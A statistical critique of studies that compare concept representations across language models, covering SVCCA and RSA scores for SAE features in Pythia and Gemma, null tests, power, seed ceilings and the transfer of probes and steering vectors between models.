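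The leading direction may also have little to do with emotion. Lan and colleagues found that the 24 features respond to only 13 of the 49 keywords. None responds to "fear", "grief" or "rage". In Pythia-70m, four respond to "free" and four to "pain", and in Pythia-160m the counts are five and four. Lan and colleagues take these counts as a sign that no keyword is heavily over-represented. That is reasonable for a score that covers many directions, but a score based on one direction can depend on just two words.

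To see how, suppose that the four "free" features share one decoder vector and the four "pain" features share another. The other sixteen vectors are perpendicular to these and to each other, and all the vectors have the same length. The direction of greatest variance then runs from "free" to "pain". It accounts for only 18% of the variance, and the other sixteen features all project to the same point on it, halfway between the two groups. If both models have this structure, their score is exactly 1, and the shuffled mean is about 0.16. The score would reflect only that "free" features differ from "pain" features in both models.

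Real features for the same word are unlikely to be identical, so this is an extreme case. One could easily check how close the real data come to it by removing the "free" and "pain" features and recomputing the score.

The paper also includes representational similarity analysis (RSA), a measure that doesn't depend on a single direction. RSA computes the distance between every pair of features in each model, then correlates the ranks of these distances across the models. With 24 features, each model has 276 distances. Shuffled pairs score about zero on average because rank correlations can be negative.

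In the Pythia comparison, the RSA score is 0.46 for emotions and 0.76 for month names. For countries it is only 0.10, although their SVCCA score is 0.72. We would expect this gap if the two models shared one strong direction for countries and not much else.

An RSA score of 0.46 is high for this paper. The whole-layer comparison between Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, two models that should be very similar, gives 0.25. The higher score is some evidence that the emotion features correspond in more than one direction. But repeated words could also raise the RSA score, because features for the same word are likely to be close together in both models.

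### When the higher score is the weaker evidence

In the Gemma comparison, the country group scores higher than the nature group (0.39 compared with 0.30), but only the nature group passes Test 1. The country group has 21 features and the nature group has 51. For a single correlation, the highest 5% of chance scores start at about 0.43 with 21 features and 0.28 with 51, so the country score is just below its threshold and the nature score is just above.

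Neither result provides much evidence about how similar the models are. The calibrated score is zero for countries and about 0.03 for nature. The country features might correspond better than the nature features, but 21 features are too few to tell.

Lan and colleagues note that countries pass the test in Pythia but not in Gemma. But the difference between the correlations, 0.72 with 32 features in Pythia and 0.39 with 21 in Gemma, is not significant. If the true correlations were equal, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten, so these results don't show that the Pythia models represent countries more similarly than the Gemma models do.

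Ranking concepts within one pair of models is just as uncertain. Emotions have the highest score in the table, 0.83, but with 24 rows that sample correlation is compatible with true values from about 0.64 to 0.92. The range for countries in Pythia is about 0.50 to 0.85, so these results don't show that the two models represent emotions more similarly than countries.

(These calculations treat each score as an ordinary correlation between independent rows. Near-duplicate features would make the ranges wider.)

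### The random groups in Test 2

Lan and colleagues report that every concept passed Test 2 at every layer, but they give no scores or p-values.

Whether Test 2 is informative depends on how the random features were paired. The paper says the test "uses a correlation matrix only between the two subsets, not between the entire space". This most likely means that a random group was drawn from each model and features were then matched only within those two groups. If so, most features' real matches would have been missing from the other group.

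The whole-layer matching left 4,796 one-to-one pairs between these two Pythia layers. If we draw 24 features from each side at random, the two groups will contain 24 × 24 / 4,796, or about 0.12, real pairs on average, and nearly nine draws in ten will contain none. The emotion groups are very different, because "pain" features in one model can match "pain" features in the other.

Test 2 is therefore close to another shuffle test, and passing it adds little to passing Test 1.

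It is also odd that every concept passed Test 2. Randomly matched groups of 21 features should have almost the same chance scores as shuffled pairs, so Gemma's countries, with p = 0.07 on Test 1, should have been borderline on Test 2. The matching within random groups may have lowered the chance scores. Or "passed" may mean only that the concept scored above the random average, since the paper describes a comparison with a mean score.

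A claim about emotions needs a control that uses equally large groups of correlated features, matched over the entire space. The paper leaves this control to future work.

### Random weights and different seeds

The randomised copy of Pythia-70m scores very low, so Lan and colleagues conclude that the similarity between trained models reflects what the models compute and doesn't come only from patterns in the text.

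The SAEs in this comparison are weaker than those in the main experiments. Lan and colleagues trained them on 100 million tokens, while EleutherAI trained the main ones on 8.2 billion. In other comparisons, only 2–4% of the weaker SAEs' feature pairs remained after filtering, compared with 20–30% for the better ones. So some of the drop to 1% in the random comparison comes from the SAEs, and we can't tell how much comes from the random weights.

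The random-weights baseline also covers whole layers rather than concepts, so the paper has no such baseline for the 0.83. One per cent of 32,768 features is about 330 pairs. If emotion features were as common among these as in the main comparison, there would be only one or two, too few to compute a score.

The seed comparison is more worrying because it shows how much retraining an SAE alone can lower the score, even with the same model and layer. Lan and colleagues trained two sets of SAEs on Pythia-70m that differed in their random seeds. SAEs for the same layer had an average score of 0.376, while an SAE compared with itself scores 1.

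The 0.376 is for whole layers and the weaker SAEs, so it doesn't show that emotions are more similar across two models than a layer is to itself. The paper has no seed comparison for the Pythia SAEs behind the main results, so the 0.83 could fall a lot, or even rise, if those SAEs were retrained.

A score based on one direction would be especially sensitive to retraining. If two directions carry almost the same variance, a small change in the SAE can swap their order. The score then compares the first direction in one SAE with the former second direction in the other, and it could drop to almost zero even though both SAEs span the same space.

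When Lan and colleagues compared EleutherAI's SAEs with their own on the same layers of Pythia-70m, they found some similarity at layers 1, 3 and 5 but almost none at layers 2 and 4. They suggest that different training data may be responsible. That's possible, but it's hard to see why the data would affect only layers 2 and 4. A swap between the leading direction and the next one seems at least as likely an explanation.

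### Layer 0 and the number of tests

Pythia-70m has 6 layers and Pythia-160m has 12, which gives 72 pairs of layers. Lan and colleagues excluded the 17 pairs that include layer 0 of either model because these were never significant. They disclose this, and it doesn't change any other p-value, but "almost all layer pairs" in their results means almost all of the remaining 55.

The failures at layer 0 are further evidence that matching features by their activations doesn't guarantee a significant score. The main figures leave out these pairs, even though they provide one of the better arguments for the method.

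The paper lists eight keyword groups for its concept tests. With 55 layer pairs for Pythia and 24 for Gemma, that makes up to 632 tests each with SVCCA and RSA. If nothing corresponded, about 32 of the 632 tests for each method would have p-values below 0.05. The main tables present one pair of middle layers for each model family, and middle layers are where scores tend to be highest.

A thousand shuffles can't produce a p-value small enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 440 Pythia tests. The formula for a single correlation gives a rough answer instead, and the next table applies it to four of the Pythia concepts.

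| Concept | Features | Score | Approximate p | Multiplied by 440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.0000005 | 0.0002 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.000003 | 0.002 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.50 | 0.004 | 1 |

All four have a reported p-value of 0.00, but only emotions and countries remain significant after the correction. Time and calendar would also easily remain significant because their groups are so large. Multiplying by 440 is stricter than necessary because neighbouring layers resemble each other.

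Repeated words also weaken the evidence here. If the 24 emotion features count as only 13 independent rows, one for each keyword, the p-value for a correlation of 0.83 rises to about 0.0005. The correlation then remains significant after correcting for the 55 layer pairs, but not after correcting for all 440 tests. The true number of independent rows is probably between 13 and 24.

### A larger gap in size: Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B

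*Semantic Convergence* applied almost the same method to two Gemma models, one with over four times as many parameters as the other. For whole layers, the highest score was 0.73, between layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one. Shuffled pairs averaged between 0.005 and 0.034.

Lan and colleagues compared the same two models and got 0.70 for layers 11 and 21, with a shuffled mean of 0.009. They used only ten shuffles to save computing time, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/11, or about 0.09. This limit hardly matters because the gap between the two scores is so large. The two teams found similar scores in the middle layers, but they used much the same procedure, so any flaw in it would affect both results.

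*Semantic Convergence* also tested combined concepts. It merged two keyword lists, so that each model contributed features for both concepts, and computed one score for the merged group.

| Merged concepts | Layers (2B and 9B) | Score | Shuffled mean | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions and time | 10 and 10 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Nature and people | 10 and 10 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.0 |
| Countries and people | 10 and 19 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

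The last row can't be right if p is the share of shuffled scores at or above the observed one. If only 2% of the shuffled scores were 0.03 or higher, then even if all of those were 1, the shuffled mean could be at most 0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 1, or about 0.05, but the reported mean is 0.13. For a single correlation, a shuffled mean of 0.13 implies about 38 feature pairs, and the p-value should then be about 0.86.

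The 0.02 might be a misprint, or the code might have counted the scores below the observed one. The paper concludes that the two models don't represent the combination of countries and people similarly, and suggests that the models rarely group the two concepts during training. A reader who looked only at the p-value would conclude that the similarity is significant.

The data don't establish that explanation. The shuffle test gives no evidence of correspondence here, but a score near zero isn't evidence that the models differ. If the score compares one direction, merging two concepts may change which direction comes first. For example, the leading direction might separate countries from people in one model and kings from clerks in the other. The layers also differ between the rows, so the low score might be due more to layer 19 than to the choice of concepts.

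The paper also tested short phrases that combine an emotion word with a time word. These scored 0.27 and 0.53 at two pairs of layers, with shuffled means of 0.02. The paper takes this as evidence that early layers represent phrases more strongly than single words. The scores are clearly above chance, but they come from only one group of phrases, and the paper calls the experiment preliminary.

### Which claims stand

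The best-supported claim is that matched features correspond across models. Shuffling the pairs removes most of the score for nearly every concept in the tables, and also for whole layers other than layer 0. With k = 1, CCA's search can't have produced the score. RSA, which uses all the directions, also shows a correspondence for every Pythia concept in the paper's table, though often a weak one.

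The claim that middle layers are the most similar has reasonable support. Chance can't explain the pattern in Pythia, because the whole-layer comparisons have 1,880 to 7,553 pairs and their chance means are all below 0.02. Individual scores are less reliable. One layer pair's score rose from 0.03 to 0.35 when Lan and colleagues changed a single filter, so a difference between two neighbouring layers might not mean much.

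The claim that the models share an emotion subspace is much weaker. The SVCCA score probably covers one direction out of 23. The features respond to 13 words, with "free" and "pain" making up about a third of the keyword matches. Emotions may well correspond in more than one direction, as the RSA score suggests, but 0.83 doesn't measure how many.

There is no good evidence yet that the similarity is specific to emotions, or that concept groups are more similar than other groups of well-matched features. Lan and colleagues conclude that semantic subspaces are more similar than non-semantic ones, but Test 2 can't support this if the features in the random groups were no longer paired with their matches. The missing test would take little work, because the researchers already have 4,796 matched pairs for these two layers. They could draw 24 pairs at random a few thousand times, with the same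 mix of repeated words, and count how often the score reaches 0.83.

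## From a significant score to a meaningful one

A low p-value rules out a complete absence of correspondence between two networks. The difficulty of getting a low p-value depends mostly on the number of rows, so a score can be significant when the networks share almost nothing and not significant when they share a lot.

### Power

For a score based on one direction per model, even a trivial correlation of about 0.03 is significant at the 5% level with 4,796 matched pairs, the number Lan and colleagues had for two Pythia layers. With 24 pairs, the correlation has to exceed 0.40 to be significant, and the test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about 70% of the time.

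The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real effect, and researchers often aim for 80%. With 24 rows, a test reaches 80% power only if the true correlation is at least 0.55.

Comparing more directions doesn't remove the problem. Suppose two networks have 20 retained directions each and 1,001 independent rows. One pair of directions has a true correlation of 0.27, and the other nineteen pairs are unrelated. The mean squared correlation rises from 0.020 to about 0.0235, which is enough for a significant result about 80% of the time. A paper could then report that the two subspaces correspond (p < 0.05), although only one of the 20 pairs is related, and only weakly.

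An analyst can estimate power for real activations by planting a correspondence of known strength:

1. Shuffle the rows of Y to remove any real correspondence.
2. Scale one retained column of X and one of Y to unit variance, and replace the Y column with r times the X column plus √(1 − r²) times itself.
3. Run the whole test and record whether the result is significant.
4. Repeat a few hundred times for several values of r.

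If the rows are grouped into documents, the shuffles have to move whole documents, as before. A negative result is much more informative if the paper also states the weakest correspondence the test would usually have detected.

### How many rows CCA needs

Detecting a shared direction takes fewer rows than measuring it. CCA picks the combinations that correlate best in the sample, which inflates the correlation. When k and N are both large, the theory behind Wachter's law also covers a single shared direction. If its true correlation r is high enough to stand out from chance, the sample correlation is close to

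(1 − c)r + c/r, where c = k/N.

(At the lowest r that stands out, this equals 2√(c(1 − c)), the largest chance correlation.)

The direction is also uncertain. If we already knew the right direction in Y, CCA would reduce to ordinary regression, and for Gaussian data the squared correlation between the estimated and true directions in X would be roughly r² / (r² + k(1 − r²)/(N − k)). CCA must estimate both directions, so it needs more rows than this formula implies. The last column below gives the minimum number of rows per retained direction for a correlation of 0.9 between the estimated and true directions.

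| True correlation | Sample correlation, 10 rows per direction | 50 rows per direction | 100 rows per direction | Minimum rows per direction for a stable direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | hidden among chance values up to 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 3 |

With ten rows per direction, a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.65, barely above the largest chance value. A comparison with twenty-four features and five retained directions has fewer than five rows per direction. An analyst could still detect a strong correspondence there, but should be reluctant to interpret which features contribute most to a canonical direction. Fifty independent rows per direction seems a sensible target when the true correlations may be moderate.

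### Setting an upper reference

A calibrated score of 1 means perfect similarity, but few real comparisons could reach it, because researchers estimate concept subspaces from limited data and training the same network twice gives somewhat different representations. We therefore need to know what score the procedure gives when the two subspaces are as similar as they could reasonably be.

A split-half comparison measures the error from limited data. The researcher splits the sentences into two halves and finds an emotion subspace from each half in the same network. The score between the two subspaces, computed on a third set of sentences, is a ceiling for comparisons that use half the data. When k = 1 and the errors in the two halves are independent, a split-half correlation of h implies a ceiling of about 2h/(1 + h) for directions found from all the sentences, so 0.80 becomes 0.89. Two networks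 with the same underlying direction and ceilings of 0.9 and 0.6 would score about √(0.9 × 0.6), or 0.73.

Splitting the data leaves the network unchanged, so it can't measure variation from training. Measuring that variation requires networks that differ only in their random seed. If the rows are SAE features, the SAEs also need different seeds, since retraining the SAE alone can lower the score a lot.

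In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) used seeds as a reference in this way. They deleted principal components from the last layer of the language model BERT, starting with the smallest. They called the change detectable once the damaged layer was further from the original than a layer from another seed typically was. They also trained a linear classifier on the remaining activations to recognise the sentiment of film reviews. Before any deletion, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

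| Measure | Components deleted before the change was detectable | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Under CKA, a layer that had lost most of its usable information about sentiment was still as similar to the original as a retrained network was. A score near the seed ceiling therefore doesn't guarantee that two networks are interchangeable, and each measure needs its own ceiling.

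Once we have a ceiling, we can place a concept's score between it and the null threshold τ:

position = (score − τ) / (ceiling − τ).

Suppose two models score 0.60 for emotions, the shuffled threshold is 0.35, and pairs of the same model trained from different seeds average 0.75. The calibrated score is 0.38, but the position between the threshold and the seed average is 0.63, because even retraining the same model wouldn't give a score of 1. The 0.75 ceiling is also an estimate. If individual pairs of seeds range from 0.65 to 0.85, the position ranges from 0.83 down to 0.50, and a careful paper would report that range. The score, threshold and ceiling all have to come from the same rows, retained dimension and layer search.

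If the ceiling is barely above the threshold, the formula is unstable, and researchers can't learn much from the comparison, whatever the score. They should check this before they compare different models. Training a large language model from several seeds is rarely affordable, but some small models, including Pythia-70m, are publicly available in versions trained from different seeds.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

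Two networks that read the same words will both reflect their spelling, length and frequency. If the words belong to labelled classes, both networks will probably reflect the classes too. A shuffle test counts all of these similarities as correspondence.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show how much this can matter. They represented each word at each layer of a language model by the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce it. They then used CKA to compare how 1,456 words were arranged in 207 pairs of models from different families.

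| Comparison of late layers | CKA |
|---|---|
| Word labels shuffled | 0.002 |
| Middle layers replaced with random weights, output weights kept | 0.57 |
| Output weights alone | 0.64 |
| Trained models, after removing word statistics | 0.72 |
| Trained models | 0.78 |

Training the middle layers adds only 0.21 to the similarity score of 0.78. With random middle layers, the score is still 0.57, because the models' architecture lets the trained output weights influence it. Comparing against shuffled labels doesn't reveal this, so nearly all of the 0.78 looks meaningful by that test.

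Cui and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the part of each network's similarity matrix that can be predicted from the raw inputs. For CKA, which needs a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, they also remove those that the subtraction creates.

The arithmetic is close to that of a partial correlation. If two networks' tables correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with the input table, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.22, so most of the apparent agreement came from the inputs.

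In their test against random networks, the correction helped RSA as well as CKA. In the second of eight blocks, plain RSA separated either none or 28% of the trained pairs from random ones, depending on how the weights were randomised, while corrected RSA separated all of them. From the fourth block on, neither version separated any.

However, the correction may remove structure that the networks learned and share. Photographs of ships contain a lot of blue, so if two networks both learn to group ships, the raw pixels will partly predict their similarity tables, and regression attributes that part to the pixels. The problem is worse for words. Murphy and Brostow removed co-occurrence statistics and GloVe vectors, which are lists of numbers computed from which words appear near each other. Those vectors encode a good deal of meaning, so removing them removes some of what a language model is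 supposed to learn. The remaining 0.72 is therefore impressive, and it probably underestimates what training contributes.

Cui and colleagues have evidence that the correction preserves useful information. In image networks trained from different seeds, each layer was still most similar to the corresponding layer in the other network, as with plain CKA. They also found that adding squares and higher powers of the input similarity to the regression hardly improved the fit, particularly in early layers. But neither result shows how much shared structure the regression removed.

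It seems best to report the score before and after the correction and to state exactly what was removed. For emotion words, length and frequency are reasonable variables to remove, since similarity in word length is not a shared representation of emotion. Removing word vectors is a much stricter test. Passing it is strong evidence that a concept is shared, but a shared concept may still fail. For CCA, the equivalent correction is to regress the nuisance variables out of the columns, which requires the corrected shuffles described earlier.

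When the inputs have class labels, the choice of null depends on what the score is meant to show. The score will be high if both networks merely separate the twelve months. Shuffling sentences within each month preserves that separation, so it tests whether the networks correspond beyond the label.

### Do the measures track what networks do?

Even after accounting for the inputs, a high score might have little to do with how the networks behave. Ding and colleagues tested this with a design that later benchmarks have followed. They collected many versions of a representation and measured an ability f of each one, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on it. They took the most accurate version, A, as the reference. For every other version B, they computed the difference in ability, |f(A) − f(B)|, and the distance between A and B under each similarity measure. If a measure is good,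 its distances should have a high rank correlation with the differences in ability.

| What varied among the BERT models | Ability | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Classifying question–answer pairs | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and layer | Classifying sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed and deleted components | Classifying sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
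| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Projection-weighted CCA has a weak result in the top two rows because changing the seed affected it more than large changes in depth did, even though depth affects the classifier's accuracy much more. Ding and colleagues compared every layer of one BERT model with every layer of the same model and of a model with another seed. Under projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of the first model was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of its own model. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the second model from layers 4 and 10 of the first.

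Their explanation is that a new seed mostly changes the small principal components, which later layers of the same network tend to preserve. CCA gives these components too much weight. They report that projection weighting performs far better than the plain mean, so it is not the cause of the problem. A seed ceiling computed with CCA may therefore be low because of components that hardly matter.

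But some differences between seeds do matter. BERT models fine-tuned with different seeds perform about equally on ordinary text but very differently on misleading sentence pairs. In that test, projection-weighted CCA did slightly better than the other two measures. No measure was much use for antonyms or numbers, so a high similarity score may be a poor guide to how models will behave on unusual inputs.

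Ding and colleagues didn't include SVCCA. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, did, in a benchmark of 24 measures and six tests on networks for text, images and graphs. Two of the tests compare similarity scores with differences in accuracy and in individual predictions. In three others, the researchers trained groups of networks differently, for example on correct or random labels, and checked whether networks from the same group scored higher. The last test checks whether similarity falls with the distance between layers. Here are the results for one language model and one image model:

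| Test | BERT: SVCCA | BERT: CKA | ResNet-18: SVCCA | ResNet-18: CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Difference in predictions | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Random labels | 0.64 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts in the training data | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Altered training inputs | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Distance between layers | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.87 |

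SVCCA is about as good as CKA on BERT, except at ordering layers, but clearly worse on the image network. No measure was best everywhere in the benchmark, and the CCA measures generally ranked below those that compare distances, neighbours or rotated representations. For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure called distance correlation.

In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) used 35 image models to test how well each measure distinguishes pairs of models in the same family (same architecture type and training method) from pairs in different families. They scored each measure by dividing the gap between the two average similarity scores by the typical standard deviation. SVCCA did worst, at 1.02, compared with 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA, 2.96 for Procrustes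 and 1.55 for projection-weighted CCA.

Wu and colleagues kept enough directions for 99% of the variance, so k and the chance level could differ between models, which may partly explain why CCA found all the families similar. They also leave open the possibility that the families do share the linear structure CCA detects, in which case the measure would be right but not useful for telling them apart. They dropped both CCA measures from their brain-scan comparisons because the scans had so many more measurement points than images that the scores were inflated.

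SVCCA alone is therefore not enough to show that two models represent emotions in the same way. If RSA or Procrustes distance on the same rows shows much weaker similarity, the models probably share a few linear directions but not the arrangement of emotions.

### Carrying a direction into the second network

A more direct check is to test whether a steering vector or a probe (a direction used to detect a concept) that works in network A also works in network B. To transfer the direction, the researcher runs neutral text through both networks, fits a linear map from A's activations to B's, and applies that map to the direction.

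A good result needs a ceiling and several nulls:

| Direction used in network B | What it shows |
|---|---|
| B's own direction for the concept | The best effect we could expect |
| A's direction, carried through the map | The result |
| Random directions from A, carried through the same map | Whether the concept direction matters |
| Other concepts from A, carried through the same map | Whether the effect is specific |
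| A's direction, carried through a map fitted to shuffled pairs | Whether the correspondence matters |

A random direction drawn in B is too weak a control, because a fitted map sends almost everything into the directions where B's activations vary most. A carried direction could score higher than the random one without being related to the concept.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains why probes and steering vectors need different maps. A steering vector is a displacement, so we transfer it with the map from A to B. A probe w turns an activation h into a score w·h. To use A's probe on an activation h from B, we first convert h to A's coordinates with a map M from B to A. The score is then w·(Mh), which equals (Mᵀw)·h, so the transferred probe is Mᵀw.

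They transferred directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. Six ordered pairs of models and two concepts gave twelve comparisons. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Transferred steering vectors had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own vector, and did worse than the probes in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Nine comparisons were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance. Part of the steering loss may come from the maps between models, which fitted the concept texts much less well than neutral text.

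Their percentages compare carried vectors with the target model's own vector, but a reader also needs a comparison with a random direction. Sadeghi and Becker steered the same models towards admitting ignorance. On questions where a model's wrong answers were unstable, its own steering vector raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44 percentage points for Llama, 30 for Qwen and 18 for Gemma. A random direction in the same model raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points. Carried vectors achieved 30–79% of the effect of the target's own vector. For Qwen, 30% would be 9 points, the same as the random direction's effect.

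Murphy and Brostow used stricter controls in their transfer experiments. They allowed only a rotation between models, fitted it on 6,000 words, and tested it on 300 other words with different stems. Steering a model towards one word also changes the probability of related words, so they compared these side effects for a vector carried over from another model and for the target model's own vector. Across 56 ordered pairs of language models, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.72 in late layers and 0.78 in middle layers. With a rotation fitted to shuffled words, the correlation was zero or below.

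The method even worked between language models and image classifiers that had never seen text. Carrying a word's vector into the classifier raised the score of the matching image class by 3.10 nats (units of log-odds), compared with 0.06 for a shuffled rotation. That increase is 84% of the ceiling set by the best linear map, but only 23% of the ceiling set by the classifier's own vector. About two-thirds of the increase was shared with closely related classes. The class-specific part beat all the related classes in 47% of tests, compared with 29% expected by chance. The correspondence is therefore real, but much of it is between broad categories, such as dogs, rather than specific classes.

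Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that steering vectors transferred from one model to another mostly behave like the originals in Llama and GPT-2 models. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), transferred vectors that switch a model's output language worked for some languages but not others, and vectors for following format instructions worked less well.

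Tuning can narrow the gap between real and random directions. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) steered models between languages, choosing the layer, strength and position that worked best on validation data. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the real vectors beat random ones by only 0.19 to 1.29 points. The paper attributes this to the search, which could partly adapt even random directions to the task. The gap was larger on maths problems, where the real vectors scored 65.9 and the random ones 62.4. The control was fair because the random vectors were tuned the same way; otherwise the real vectors would have looked much better than they were.

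### Matching features that fail to transfer

*Features of SAEs are universal*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case in which high similarity did not imply similar function. One independent researcher wrote both the post and a longer paper, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026). The experiments used nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different seeds. At middle layers, at least 99% of SAE features had a match in another copy with a decoder cosine above 0.5, and the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93.

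By the usual standard, the copies had learned the same features. But when the researcher applied one copy's SAE to another copy's activations, the reconstructions from the second block of layers onward were worse than predicting the average activation. Rotating the activations before applying the SAE brought the explained variance back to between 0.85 and 0.99.

This is compatible with a high CCA score, since CCA ignores rotations. The post's advice to report reconstruction before and after rotation alongside any matching score is sensible.

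Its evidence is harder to interpret. The post concludes that the rotations between copies are indistinguishable from random ones. If so, the decoder vectors of different copies should be nearly perpendicular before rotation, because even the closest of 32,768 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of only about 0.2 with any given vector. The post doesn't explain how the cosines could reach 0.9. They might have been measured after rotation, or the SAEs might have started from the same weights and stayed close to them, as Paulo and Belrose suspect happened in other studies.

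The recovery after rotation also needs a stronger null. According to the post, random Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations gives an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. Rotated activations from another copy score about the same, so lining up the directions of large variance might explain the recovery even if individual features don't correspond. One could test this by aligning the principal components of the two copies in order of size, without using the pairing. A rotation in 512 dimensions also has about 131,000 free parameters, so the researcher should fit it on one set of texts and measure reconstruction on another.

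The post recommends rotating steering vectors in the same way, but any improvement from doing so is only a prediction. Testing it would take little compute on models this small, and the random directions could go through the same rotation.
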